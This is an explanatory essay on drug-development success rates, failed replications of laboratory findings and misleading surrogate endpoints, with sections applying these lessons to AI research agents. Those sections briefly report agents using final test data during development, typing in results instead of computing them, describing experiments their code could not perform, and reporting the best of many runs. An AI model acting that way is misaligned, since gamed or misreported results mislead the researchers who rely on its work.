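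On these assumptions, nearly half of the successful drugs would be false positives. That is probably too pessimistic, because the model treats all of clinical development as one fairly lenient test. If the trials let through almost no useless drugs, the same 10% success rate would mean that 12.5% of candidates had the right target. Either way, most candidates enter human trials with the wrong target. Earlier research still improves the odds a lot, since in the study's model only 0.5% of all possible pairings of a target with a disease are correct.

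The study proposes choosing drug targets using evidence from human genetics. Some people are born with a gene variant that weakens a particular protein. If they get a disease less often than other people, a drug that blocks the protein is more likely to prevent or treat that disease. In the model, doubling the share of right targets from 6.7% to 13.3% would raise the success rate from 10% to 15% without any change to the trials.

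Genetic and other biological markers can also help researchers choose patients. Wong and colleagues found an overall success rate of 10.3% when trials used such markers to select patients, compared with 5.5% when they didn't. However, this was not a randomised comparison. Companies use markers mostly in cancer, and perhaps mostly for diseases they already understand well, so the markers may not explain the whole difference.

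AstraZeneca's success rate rose from 4% to 19% after it changed how it selects drugs, according to company publications that Filipova and colleagues cite. It had introduced stricter checks on targets and safety, better dose modelling, and more use of biological markers to choose patients. Because it made these changes together, nobody can tell which of them helped. It also started from an unusually low rate, and a company that reforms after a bad run will often improve anyway, just as arthritis patients who join a trial during a flare-up often get better on placebo. Schuhmacher and colleagues put AstraZeneca's success rate for 2006 to 2022 at 13.2%, slightly below the average for large companies.

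### What a second and third test add

Better targets raise the share of claims that are true before testing. Adding more tests can also make the claims that pass more reliable. If 1% of 10,000 claims are true, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the first test passes 80 of the 100 true claims and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 14% of the claims that pass are true. The table shows the effect of further tests.

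| Tests passed | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two independent tests | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Three independent tests | 51 | 1 | 98% |
| Two tests, with a shared flaw | 64 | 260 | 20% |
| Three tests, with the same shared flaw | 51 | 248 | 17% |

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) includes the general rule in its model of drug development. Each stage multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the test's power divided by its false positive rate. Here, that factor is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. The starting ratio of 1 to 99 becomes about 1 to 6 after one test, 2.6 to 1 after two, and 41 to 1 after three. The three tests also reject almost half of the true claims.

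The factor of 16 applies to the second test only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the fifth row of the table, half of the false claims that passed the first test have a flaw that the second can't detect, as might happen if both tests use the same faulty dataset. These 248 claims all pass again, along with about 12 of the others. The second test then multiplies the ratio by only about 1.5, and four out of five passing claims are still false.

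A third test with the same weakness lowers the share of true claims among those that pass from 20% to 17%. It rejects another 20% of the true claims but hardly any of the false ones, because nearly all the remaining false claims have the flaw it can't detect. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a second test can likewise lower the quality of what passes if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with the outcome that matters. Agreement between two laboratory models is therefore poor evidence that either one predicts what will happen in patients.

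Using independent tests also means a company has to screen many more candidates to find one that passes them all, because few do well on several unrelated measures.

### Why a better test can beat ten times as many candidates

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug development became so expensive while its tools improved. The inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. By one estimate they quote, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell to a tenth of its earlier level.

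Their explanation centres on predictive validity, the correlation between a test's results and the outcome that matters. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a correlation of 0 does no better than chance. In the model, each candidate has a test score and a true quality, both following a bell curve. A company tests a large pool, keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and later finds out how many are good enough.

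The effect is easiest to see when a company picks only the top scorer. The next table uses the same bell curves and gives average results in standard deviations, a unit of spread. About one candidate in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

| Candidates tested | Predictive validity | Winner's test score | Winner's true quality | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
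| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Testing ten times as many candidates raises the true quality of the top-scoring candidate from 1.30 to 1.54. Improving predictive validity from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it from 1.30 to 1.62 with no extra candidates. Adding candidates helps less because the best score rises slowly as the pool grows, and only part of any increase reflects real quality. When predictive validity is zero, the top-scoring candidate is no better than one picked at random, however large the pool.

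In the full model, Scannell and Bosley found that raising predictive validity by 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in candidates over much of the range they examined. Many drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, or fail to detect it because their experiments are noisy. In the model, one good test also works better than several mediocre ones. In one set of conditions, a company using a single test with a validity of 0.9 would have to screen 14 candidates to find each good one. With three tests, each correlated at 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, it would have to screen 70.

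A larger pool also makes the winner's score overstate its true quality by more. In the table, the gap grows from 1.94 to 2.31 when the pool grows tenfold. Picking the highest score favours good candidates, but also candidates whose scores happen to be too high, and a larger pool contains more extreme cases of both. The winner will therefore tend to do worse in the next test than its score suggested, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

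Repeating the test can fix only part of this problem. If a score is too high because of random error, a new measurement will usually bring it down. But if a compound cures mice through a mechanism that people lack, it will cure mice again when the test is repeated. Scannell and Bosley therefore distinguish reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree, from predictive validity, meaning that the results predict what happens in patients. Larger samples can make a test more reliable without improving its predictive validity.

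They suggest that the industry used up its best laboratory models. A model that predicts human results well soon leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases for which only poor models exist. This would explain how the tests could get worse on average while the technology improved. It remains a hypothesis because predictive validity is very hard to measure. Nobody can put a large sample of compounds through several laboratory models and then through human trials. Other causes probably contributed, including the growing number of existing medicines that a new drug has to beat. Their mathematical model shows that a modest fall in predictive validity could outweigh huge gains in speed, but it doesn't show that this happened.

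Scannell and Bosley cite AstraZeneca's review of its own pipeline as evidence that goals based on the quantity of research, rather than the quality of decisions, have sometimes backfired. They advise researchers to accept a tenfold cut in the number of candidates if a more predictive test requires it.

### When research agents supply the candidates

Scannell and Bosley wrote about drugs but expected their model to apply wherever people use a series of imperfect tests to search for rare successes. That is a fair description of AI agents producing hypotheses in bulk.

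Suppose agents increase the supply from 10,000 claims to 100,000, with 1% still true. The first test then passes 5,750 claims instead of 575, and 14% of them are true, as before. If the second test is a laboratory experiment and the laboratory can run only 575 experiments, testing a random selection of the claims that passed would yield no more discoveries than before. Testing the 575 claims with the highest scores would help only to the extent that the first test predicts the experiment's result.

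The extra claims may also be worse than the original ones. If people had already proposed the most promising ideas and the extra 90,000 claims were all false, the first test would pass 80 true claims and 4,995 false ones. The share of passing claims that were true would fall from 14% to under 2%, even though the test had not changed. Readers who had learned to give some credit to claims that passed would now be wrong to do so.

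An agent can cause the same problem inside a single project by trying 1,000 versions of a method and reporting the best score. Testing the winning version once more, on data not used to choose it, removes the advantage it gained by luck. Some agents in the audit by Lee and colleagues lost this protection by using their final test data during development. Even fresh data from the same benchmark would not show whether a high-scoring method is useful elsewhere. Extra checks by the agent also add little if they share a flaw with the work, as Claude Fable 5's check for missing runs did.

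Weak tests also reject good ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dismissed promising directions after trying them on tiny datasets. A test with 20% power rejects 80 of every 100 true claims, compared with 20 at 80% power. If 1% of claims are true and the false positive rate is 5%, this drop in power also cuts the share of passing claims that are true from 14% to 4%. An agent with a fixed budget may therefore do better to test fewer hypotheses with more data for each.

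More candidates clearly help when the test is close to perfect. A proof checker accepts almost no false proofs, so an agent can submit a million attempts at a theorem and a mathematician can trust the one that passes, as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

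## Why did so many laboratory findings fail to replicate?

When scientists repeated published laboratory experiments with new cells or animals, fewer than half of the findings held up by most measures, and the effects were usually much smaller. Many of the original experiments used few animals and no blinding, and researchers tended to publish only their best results. Some findings may also have depended on conditions in a single laboratory. Drug companies, which take many of their targets from published research, were among the first to report the problem.

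### The checks at Bayer and Amgen

In 2011, scientists at the German company Bayer reported on 67 early drug projects, 47 of them in cancer, that had started from published findings. They had asked the heads of Bayer's laboratories how the company's own results compared with the published ones. They matched completely in only 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies caused long delays or, more often, ended the project. Bayer's results were no more likely to match findings that came from prestigious journals or that several independent groups had published.

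A year later, Begley and Ellis described a similar effort at the US company Amgen, where Glenn Begley had led cancer research. Over about a decade, Amgen's scientists tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" cancer papers before building on them. They succeeded with six, or 11%. Amgen had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, and such claims are less likely to be true, so the rate for ordinary papers may be higher. Amgen also required a finding to be robust enough to drive a drug programme and tested it in additional laboratory models, so an effect that was real but limited to one type of cell could count as a failure.

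Neither company named the papers it had checked. According to *The Problem of Irreproducible Bioscience Research* (2023), Amgen published only a summary and never the negative results themselves, partly because some of the original researchers had demanded confidentiality agreements before sharing materials or letting Amgen's scientists into their laboratories. Outsiders therefore can't tell how good the replications were, or which 47 papers to distrust. Some of those papers had already led to hundreds of follow-up publications, and some to clinical trials. The two companies may also have checked some of the same papers, so their results may not be fully independent. *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data* (Alberts and Kamb, 2016) announced an online channel for replication studies, which opened with three from Amgen.

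### Two projects that published their data

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to do the same kind of check in public. Its organisers chose 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and hired independent laboratories to repeat them. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 158 effects, such as a drug's effect on tumour size.

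The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative took a more ordinary sample. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* describes how the initiative drew on papers in which researchers in Brazil used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The organisers chose 20 experiments for each method and assigned each one to three laboratories. After dropouts and a quality review, 90 valid replications of 45 experiments remained.

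There is no single correct test of whether a finding has replicated. A replication may show an effect in the same direction that is too weak to be statistically significant, or a significant effect far smaller than the original. Both projects therefore used several criteria, some of which appear in the table. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

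| Result | Cancer project (97 positive effects) | Brazilian project (45 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effect in the original direction | 43% | 20% |
| New estimate inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% | 29% |
| Success on at least half of the criteria applied | 40% | 27% |
| New effect smaller than the original | 97% | 91% |
| Fall in the median effect | 85% | 90% |

If the original cancer results had been accurate, about 87% of the replications should have found a significant effect in the same direction. The replications still agreed with the originals more often than chance would predict. Among all positive effects in the cancer project, including those the original papers showed only as images, 79% went in the original direction, compared with the expected 50%. Original reports of no effect held up more often than reports of positive effects, in 12 of 15 cases.

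Some of the fall in effect sizes was to be expected even without bad practice, because the Brazilian team chose experiments with significant results, much as drug developers choose top-scoring candidates. But the median effect fell from an 80% difference between groups to 8%, which may be too small to be worth pursuing even if it is real.

### How fifty papers found treatments for a mouse

Research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, shows how such results can arise. Many laboratories test treatments on a mouse that carries about 23 copies of a mutated human gene and develops a similar disease. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that extended the mouse's life. Only one of those treatments, riluzole, had also helped patients.

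By 2008, the ALS Therapy Development Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Massachusetts, had tested more than 70 drugs on some 18,000 mice from the standard mouse model of ALS and had failed to confirm any published benefit. In *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008) used the records of 5,429 mice to work out why. They then retested eight drugs with a better design, and none extended survival. They concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise.

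Chance alone can easily produce a promising result in a small experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that untreated mice live 130 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and that we give a useless drug to one of two equal groups. With 4 mice in each group, the treated mice will live at least 5% longer on average than the others in about 18% of experiments. With 10 in each group, this happens in about 7%, and with 24, in about 1%.

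The real mice also differed in ways that could favour one group. Females tend to live longer than males, and littermates resemble one another. Some mice lose copies of the mutated gene and have a milder disease. If a few of them end up in the treated group, the drug appears to work. ALS TDI's *What's Your Number?* recommends excluding any mouse with fewer than 16 copies. Random assignment would tend to spread such differences across the groups, but less evenly when each group has only a few mice.

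Blinding matters too, even when the endpoint is survival. Researchers usually put an ALS mouse down once it can no longer right itself, and someone who knows which mice received the drug may wait a little longer before putting those mice down.

Selective publication then makes chance results look like a consensus. If 20 laboratories each tested the useless drug on groups of 10, one or two would probably see a gain of 5% or more. Those laboratories would publish their results, and the others would have little reason to. A reader would find one or two positive studies and no negative ones.

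These results also affected patients. Perrin (2014), in *Make mouse studies work*, counted about a dozen treatments that had helped animals in ALS studies and gone on to human trials in the previous decade. All but one failed, and the exception extended survival only marginally. Scientific American's *Misleading Mouse Studies Waste Medical Resources* quotes Perrin on patients who used their "one shot" at joining a trial on a drug with little evidence to support it.

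A careful mouse study can show that a published mouse result was wrong, but it may still be a poor guide to what will help patients. Riluzole, one of the eight drugs that Scott and colleagues retested, has a modest benefit in people, but it didn't extend the lives of the mice either.

### The same habits in cancer research

The cancer project found similar weaknesses when it repeated 15 animal experiments. None of the original papers reported blinding these experiments or calculating their sample sizes in advance, and only one reported assigning animals at random. Some researchers may have taken these precautions without mentioning them, but readers could not tell from the papers.

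In *The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data*, a talk to US presidential science advisers, Begley (2014) gave examples from leading journals. One survival chart, for groups of four and five mice, showed a drop equal to the death of two and a half animals. Many papers showed a single "representative" experiment and left out the rest. In an interview for Fox News' *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up*, Begley recalled telling a lead scientist that Amgen had repeated his team's experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist replied that his team had tried it six times, got the result once, and published it because it made the best story.

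Reporting one success in six attempts, reporting the best of many endpoints, and choosing among several analyses of one experiment all carry the same risk. To avoid it, the cancer project recorded the plans for its own experiments before seeing the data.

Incomplete methods made it hard even to attempt a replication. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report that none of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the authors. Papers left out details such as how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse or when they took a measurement. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply. For 68% of the experiments, the team could obtain none of the original data.

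### Were the replicators at fault?

Scientists whose results Amgen questioned most often replied, "you didn't do it right". This objection is reasonable, because cells can behave differently depending on how a laboratory grows them, and a newcomer may lack skills that nobody thought to write down. Like any experiment, a replication can also produce a false negative.

When Amgen's scientists could not confirm a finding, they tried to contact the authors, exchange materials and repeat the work under the authors' direction, sometimes in the authors' laboratory. According to Begley's talk, some of the original investigators could not reproduce their data even with their own materials, but Amgen's secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying this.

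The cancer project left a public record of its work, and outside experts reviewed each protocol before experiments began. The laboratories used original materials where they could, and usually larger samples than the original experiments. If poorly done replications were the main problem, more findings might be expected to replicate when the original researchers had shared materials or given good advice. Errington and colleagues found no consistent link with either, but they had only 50 experiments to examine. Problems with the replications may well explain some of the failures, because the work seldom went exactly to plan. About two-thirds of the protocols needed changes once experiments were under way, and the laboratories could make only 41% of those changes.

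The Brazilian project could compare replications of the same experiment with one another. The laboratories didn't know the original results, so they had no reason to try to match or contradict them. Their results differed more from the original than from each other, which suggests that something about the published experiments, such as selective reporting, explains part of the gap. The laboratories' results also differed considerably from each other, so local conditions and mistakes must explain some of the gap too.

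The replicators made mistakes. Almost every replication departed from its protocol in some way, and reviewers who had not seen the results rejected 53 of the 143 completed replications, though including those barely changed the success rate. After releasing a first version of the paper, the organisers found errors in the data they had compiled and revised 26 replications. The measurements also varied more than planned, which made real effects harder to detect, but the success rate among experiments with adequate power was still only 26–38%, depending on the criterion.

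Replicators' errors therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the failures, although they could explain any particular one. For a company choosing a drug target, the cause of a failure may not matter much. An effect that competent laboratories can't obtain with the authors' help is a weak basis for treating patients in hundreds of hospitals.

*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks which ideas to try in patients. The replication projects show that this research passes many false ideas, but they give little evidence of how many good ones it rejects.

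### Testing stroke treatments in six laboratories

Stroke researchers have tried to address this problem by borrowing methods from human trials. Many treatments had protected the brains of laboratory animals after a stroke, but none had worked in people. In 2019, the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke set up the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network to test potential treatments more rigorously in animals. *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke* describes the network's main safeguards: central random assignment, concealment of which treatment each animal received, and automated analysis of the outcomes.

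Six university laboratories tested five drugs and one physical treatment on mice and rats, using the same procedure to cause a stroke. As *Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke* explains, they began with healthy young animals, then tested old animals and those with conditions such as obesity or high blood pressure, which are common in stroke patients. More than 2,400 animals survived the surgery and entered the main analysis, far more than a typical laboratory could study alone.

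The network compared each treatment's results with two boundaries at successive stages. It dropped treatments that fell below the futility boundary, where further testing was unlikely to show a benefit, and kept testing those between the two boundaries. This saved animals and money for the better candidates. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* reports that after four stages only one treatment, uric acid, had crossed the efficacy boundary.

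Whether uric acid helps patients is still uncertain. A human trial had already found no overall benefit. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, it did seem to help 45 patients whose clots doctors had removed mechanically, but researchers identified that group only after seeing the results. The animal work gives some support for a benefit in such patients, because the network caused strokes by blocking an artery with a filament and then withdrawing it, which resembles removing a clot. A further trial in these patients was planned. The network's design guards well against luck and bias in a single laboratory, but all six laboratories used the filament method, so their agreement can't show whether that method predicts what happens in people.

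### How often animal results lead to treatments

Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, tracked the outcomes of 1,257 small-animal studies of treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage. The studies were published between 1990 and 2010, which left at least 15 years for a treatment to reach patients. The results depend on what counts as success. In the last three rows of the table, each definition includes the approvals in the rows above it.

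| Definition of success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment reached a human trial for the same or a related use | 251 of 1,257 studies | 20.0% |
| New kind of drug, approved for the injury tested in animals | 3 of 83 drugs | 3.6% |
| Also counting approvals with caveats, such as a drug from an established class | 7 of 83 drugs | 8.4% |
| Also counting approvals only in certain countries | 12 of 83 drugs | 14.5% |
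| Also counting approvals for a different condition | 41 of 83 drugs | 49.4% |

The 20% in the first row is a share of studies, several of which may have tested the same drug, while the 3.6% in the second is a share of drugs with enough clinical data to classify. The two figures therefore don't show a fall within one group. Including drugs that never reached a trial would lower the strict rate further. But 27 of the 83 drugs were still experimental or had no route to approval, as with some food supplements, so lack of approval doesn't always mean a drug failed. With only three successes, the strict rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 10%.

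Entry into a human trial is a poor measure of whether an animal finding was right. Progesterone looked promising in rodents with brain injuries, then showed no benefit in two Phase 3 trials with more than 2,000 patients in total. Only 18% of the animal studies clearly used a sound method of random assignment, and only 34% clearly blinded the people who assessed the outcome. Entwistle and colleagues blame rodent models for much of the poor record, but acknowledge that their data can't separate problems with the models from problems with the human trials.

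### What rerunning an agent's code can show

Errington and colleagues distinguish three ways to check a finding, and the distinction is useful for AI-generated research. A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the same data. A robustness check tries other reasonable analyses on the same data. A replication collects new data.

Reproduction is a good way to catch a false report. Rerunning complete code would reveal many of the wrong numbers that Lee and colleagues found in agents' papers. It would also show where an agent had typed in a result instead of computing it, or described an experiment that its code could not perform.

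Suppose an AI agent analysed one of the small ALS studies and correctly reported that the treated mice lived 5% longer. Anyone who reran its code would get the same 5%. If someone had recorded each mouse's sex and number of gene copies, a robustness check might show that the gain disappears when males and females are analysed separately, or when mice with few gene copies are left out. If the treated mice lived longer by chance, probably only a study with new mice would show it.

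In computing research, new data can be easy to get. A checker can rerun a machine-learning experiment with different random seeds to see whether the agent had a lucky run, then test whether the method works elsewhere by trying it on a dataset the agent never used. But rerunning a simulation with new random numbers can't show whether the result holds outside the simulation.

Agents have one advantage over the laboratories in the cancer project. Code specifies every step of a computer experiment, so a replicator shouldn't have to ask the original researchers what they did. That helps only if the agent's developers release everything needed to repeat a run, and the developers of most systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues had not. When an agent directs work in a physical laboratory, the code leaves out much of what matters, such as the condition of the cells and how a technician handled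 them.

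## When can a stand-in measure replace the outcome that matters?

A surrogate endpoint can replace the outcome patients care about if treatments that improve the surrogate reliably improve the outcome too. It isn't enough that people with better surrogate values live longer. Cardiologists learned this from drugs that corrected a warning sign but increased deaths. AI-generated research has a similar problem because developers often use benchmark scores and AI reviewers' ratings as stand-ins for the scientific value of their agents' work.

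### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and increased deaths

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. According to Wiki Journal Club, earlier trials had been too small to show whether the drugs helped. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, compared three of the drugs with placebo.

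Before assigning treatments at random, the researchers gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded, according to Veeva's summary. Only responders entered the main trial, so the stand-in measure had already improved in every patient in it. In April 1989, the researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The table pools results for these two drugs over an average follow-up of 10 months, using figures from NEJM Journal Watch (1991), Wiki Journal Club and the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

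| Result | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths or cardiac arrests from an irregular heartbeat | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Deaths from shock after another heart attack | 11 (1.5%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| Alive after one year | 90% | 95% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, which a doctor could hardly have noticed in a clinic. The abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reports no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure or non-fatal heart attacks. A patient who died suddenly would have seemed to die of the heart disease the drug was meant to treat.

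The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers changed the entry rules to find patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They stopped this part early in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

### Better cholesterol, more deaths

The drug torcetrapib blocked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. It raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and lowered LDL, the "bad" one. People with high HDL and low LDL have fewer heart attacks. Blocking CETP also slowed artery disease in rabbits (Barter, 2009, *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management*).

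*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported the decisive trial, which randomised 15,067 patients. All took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, patients on torcetrapib had 72% higher HDL and 25% lower LDL than at the start. But 93 of them died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, and major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent. Pfizer halted development in December 2006, after the trial's monitoring board found the excess deaths. Earlier that week, according to Patient Care, an executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval.

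Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) describes two main explanations for torcetrapib's harm. The drug might have had a harmful side effect unrelated to CETP, or blocking CETP might itself be harmful, perhaps because the resulting HDL didn't work normally. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, so blood pressure alone is a poor explanation. Another possible cause was aldosterone, a hormone that increased on the drug.

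Later evidence suggests that a side effect caused the earlier drug's harm. In a 2017 trial with more than 30,000 patients, anacetrapib, another CETP blocker, reduced major coronary events by about 9% and did not increase deaths. Many researchers had hoped for a far larger reduction because the drug doubled HDL.

### How a surrogate can mislead

The table shows four ways a treatment can improve a surrogate without improving the outcome. More than one can apply to the same drug.

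| Problem | Causal path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is a sign of the disease, not a cause of the outcome | Damaged heart → extra beats; damaged heart → death | Suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place |
| The treatment has a separate harmful effect | Drug → better surrogate; drug → new harm | Torcetrapib, if a side effect caused the deaths |
| The disease has other routes to the outcome | Tumour → death; spread to other organs → death | A drug shrinks the main tumour but doesn't stop the spread |
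| The treatment breaks the usual link between surrogate and outcome | Drug → denser but weaker bone | In a 1990 trial, sodium fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35%, but the women had more fractures outside the spine |

If the extra heartbeats were only a sign of damage, that would explain why suppressing them saved no lives, but not why more patients died on the drugs. The drugs must also have done harm. How they did so was unknown when the trial ended, but cardiologists now commonly suspect that they slowed electrical signals in the heart, which can trigger a fatal rhythm when part of the heart is short of blood.

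### Two tests of a surrogate

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace an outcome completely. Researchers usually check four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

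The fourth criterion is the most demanding. It requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome: P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Suppose 20% of patients with a bad blood marker die within five years, compared with 10% of those with a good one. On placebo, 80% have a bad marker, so 18% die (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%). A drug reduces the share with a bad marker to 30%. If it has no other effect, deaths fall to 13%. If it also adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way, 19% die, more than on placebo, even though the marker improves just as much. Testing the fourth criterion would reveal this harm, because patients on the drug would die more often than patients on placebo with the same marker value.

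In practice, the criteria are hard to use. Checking them requires a trial large enough to measure the outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. It also involves comparing patients with the same marker value, which loses some of the protection of random assignment, because patients who reach a good value on placebo may have been healthier to begin with than those who needed a drug to reach it. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one drug may also not meet them for another, because the drugs may have different side effects.

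The trial-level test addresses the last problem by comparing many trials. For each trial, researchers record how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome, then check how well the first predicts the second. This is close to what Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity, but applied to trials instead of compounds. A surrogate can predict the outcome among individual patients and still fail this test. For example, cancer patients whose tumours shrink may live longer partly because they were less ill to begin with. If so, a drug that shrinks more tumours might not necessarily extend lives.

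Blood pressure is a good stand-in by this test. A 2016 analysis of 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by about 20% and deaths by about 13%. The trials covered several classes of drug that work in different ways, so a side effect of one class is unlikely to explain the pattern. One exception is doxazosin, which researchers in a large US trial stopped giving patients in 2000 because they developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older diuretic, although blood pressure in the two groups differed by only a few points.

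HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is another successful surrogate. The virus causes the disease, and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so the measure is close to the cause. Once combinations of drugs could keep the virus suppressed, deaths from AIDS fell sharply, and the FDA came to accept lasting suppression as grounds for full approval. CD4 immune cell count, an earlier surrogate, was less reliable. The Concorde trial assigned about 1,750 infected people without symptoms to start zidovudine either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts but did not improve survival over three years.

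### Approval before the outcome is known

The FDA began using CD4 counts to approve drugs when it had little other evidence. In the late 1980s, AIDS was nearly always fatal and activists were demanding faster access to experimental drugs. More than a thousand of them protested at the agency's headquarters in October 1988. In 1992, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

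The standard is deliberately weaker than either of the tests above, and its main use has shifted from HIV to cancer. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) report in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. The usual surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. In the evidence they cite, these measures are weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life.

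Naci and colleagues followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received the drugs during the early-access period.

- About 80% took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to regular approval, and 17% for a use that was later withdrawn.
- Only 45% took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit.
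- Patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life in total, 68% of it from just three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer.

The gap between 80% and 45% arises partly because confirmatory trials often don't measure survival as their main outcome. Naci and colleagues cite earlier research that found the confirmatory evidence also rested on a surrogate in more than half of accelerated approvals. Like the first trial, such a confirmatory trial can fail to show whether patients live longer.

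The study doesn't show that the remaining drugs were useless. Some trials may have been too small or too short to detect longer survival, and control-group patients often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides its benefit. A drug can also help people feel better without extending their lives. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers 1992 to 2022, 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit, and 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life showed an improvement. The total of 76,164 years is a modeled estimate that extrapolates from trial results to older patients in ordinary care.

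Early approval was clearly right for some drugs. Imatinib transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, and patients benefited from getting it early. The larger failure has been in the follow-up. Naci and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of the uses given early approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial.

### The dispute over aducanumab

The most contested accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an antibody made by Biogen that clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two nearly identical Phase 3 trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. In one trial, data that arrived later showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no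 benefit.

In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021, the agency approved the drug anyway, using the reduction in amyloid as a surrogate, and three of the advisers resigned.

Supporters of the decision could point out that the drug removed a large amount of amyloid, that no available treatment slowed the disease, and that the law requires only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Their case strengthened in 2022, when lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of about 1,800 people. The FDA gave it full approval the next year.

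Critics replied that several earlier drugs had reduced amyloid without helping patients. A 2021 *BMJ* analysis pooled 14 trials of amyloid-lowering drugs and found that lowering amyloid led to little or no improvement in thinking and memory, so amyloid performed poorly on something close to the trial-level test. Brain scans also showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose, though many had no symptoms.

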